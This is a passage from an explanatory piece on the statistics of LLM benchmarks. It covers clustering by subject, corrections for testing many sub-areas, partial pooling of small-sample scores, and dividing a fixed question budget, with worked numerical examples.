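The same reasoning applies to whole subjects. Kotawala looked at two models 6.6 points apart on MMLU-Pro. If the questions are treated as independent, 432 would be enough to confirm the lead. But the lead came largely from particular subjects, so allowing for clustering by subject raised the number to about 13,600, more than the test contains. The larger number is relevant to whether the lead would carry over to new subjects, and *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) recommends reading such results that way. Someone who cares only about the subjects in the test doesn't need to correct for clustering.

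### Testing 50 sub-areas produces false alarms

Suppose a model's true score is 65% in all 50 sub-areas of a field. If a builder tests each one for a shortfall at the 5% level, two or three will appear to have a gap by chance (50 × 0.05 = 2.5). If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%. With 25 questions per sub-area, the lowest of the 50 scores would typically be about 44%, 21 points below the true score.

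The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 50 sub-areas, each test uses a 0.1% level, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. A score must then be at least 3.29 standard errors from 65%, instead of 1.96, to count as significantly different. Detecting a ten-point shortfall with 80% power now takes about 390 questions per sub-area, or 19,500 for the whole benchmark. If the builder keeps 180 per sub-area, the power falls from 80% to about a third, so the benchmark will miss most real ten-point gaps.

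A less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported gaps. It had a power of 26%, compared with 21% for Bonferroni, in simulations of right-or-wrong scores in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), but it can't make up for a shortage of questions.

Builders can also run fewer tests. If they name five sub-areas of special concern before seeing any results, they need to correct for only five tests. They still need to correct for all 50 if they pick the five lowest-scoring sub-areas afterwards, because they have then in effect tested every one.

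### Partial pooling

Instead of testing each sub-area separately, researchers can use the rest of the domain to steady a score that comes from few questions. Suppose a model answers 5 of 10 questions on child labour correctly and averages 70% across the domain. Partial pooling combines the two results. If the domain average gets the weight of 20 questions, the estimate is

(5 + 20 × 0.70) / (10 + 20) = 19/30 ≈ 63%

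The right weight depends on how much the model's true scores differ between sub-areas. It is about 20 if those scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the standard deviation were only 5 points, a score of 50% on ten questions would more likely be bad luck, and the weight would rise to about 80. The average affects the estimate less when there are more questions. With 100 right answers out of 200 and a weight of 20, the estimate would be 52%.

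In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) tested a more elaborate form of pooling on four small models. They combined each topic's raw score with a prediction based on the model, its confidence and the topic, instead of with the domain average. They drew small samples from large benchmarks and compared the estimates with scores on the full data. Pooling reduced the average squared error by about 30% compared with raw scores. When every topic had the same number of questions, the typical reduction was 19% with ten questions per topic and 14% with 50.

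That improvement is an average over all topics, and pooling can make the estimate for an unusual topic worse. If the true score on child labour is 50%, the formula will give 63% on average, shrinking a 20-point shortfall to seven points. If the field requires 60%, the model would pass on the pooled score even though its true score is too low.

In this example, pooling still gives a slightly smaller typical error than the raw score, because a score based on ten questions is so unreliable. The raw score is the better estimate once the true score is more than about 22 points below the domain average. A gap that large is most likely when a sub-area has little in common with the rest of the field, such as a new rule that hardly appears in the model's training text.

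Fogliato and colleagues warn that their intervals are right on average across topics but not necessarily for any one topic, which makes them risky for testing whether a particular sub-area has a gap. Xie and colleagues' MMLU analysis also pools across subjects, so it could obscure real departures, such as the one in college mathematics.

Pooling only similar sub-areas can reduce the danger. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) shares information between the parts of a domain but treats separate domains as independent. A sustainability benchmark could pool child labour with forced labour but not with emissions. Builders should also publish the raw score and the number of questions beside any pooled estimate, so readers can see how much the estimate relies on other sub-areas.

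### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose a benchmark builder can include at most 1,800 questions. The table shows the results of different ways of dividing them among sub-areas, assuming that the questions are independent and the true score is compared with a fixed 65%.

| Sub-areas | Questions in each | Margin for each score | Shortfall detected with 80% power | The same after Bonferroni correction |
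|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 180 | ±7 points | 10 points | 13 points |
| 20 | 90 | ±10 points | 14 points | 20 points |
| 50 | 36 | ±16 points | 23 points | 33 points |

With ten sub-areas, the builder can publish a score for each and identify those that fall well short of the standard. But the benchmark doesn't test the other 40, so its average covers only those ten. With 50 sub-areas, the builder can report an average for the whole field with a margin of about two points, but can't reliably rank the sub-areas. Only very large gaps will stand out, and other low scores only suggest where to test further.

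Some benchmark builders base their main conclusions on larger groups of questions and treat results from smaller groups as tentative. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026), a plan for a translation test in two Namibian languages, bases its headline scores on 180 items. It treats scores on particular language problems, with about nine items each, only as clues to where a system struggles. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of how models edit text in images, bases its conclusions on five broad categories with at least 56 items each and calls the order of its 19 narrower types exploratory.

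A builder can also split the budget into two stages. The first stage uses 1,250 questions, 25 in each of the 50 sub-areas. The builder then writes new questions for any sub-area where the model gets 12 or fewer right. The remaining 550 questions are enough for about 180 in each of three sub-areas, and about three sub-areas would score that low by chance if the model's true score were 65% in all of them. The second-stage scores should count only the new questions, because the sub-areas were selected partly for bad luck in the first stage.

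The first stage would catch 94% of sub-areas with a true score of 35%, 69% of those at 45%, and only 31% of those at 55%. The builder therefore couldn't report that the sub-areas left out of the second stage have no ten-point gaps.
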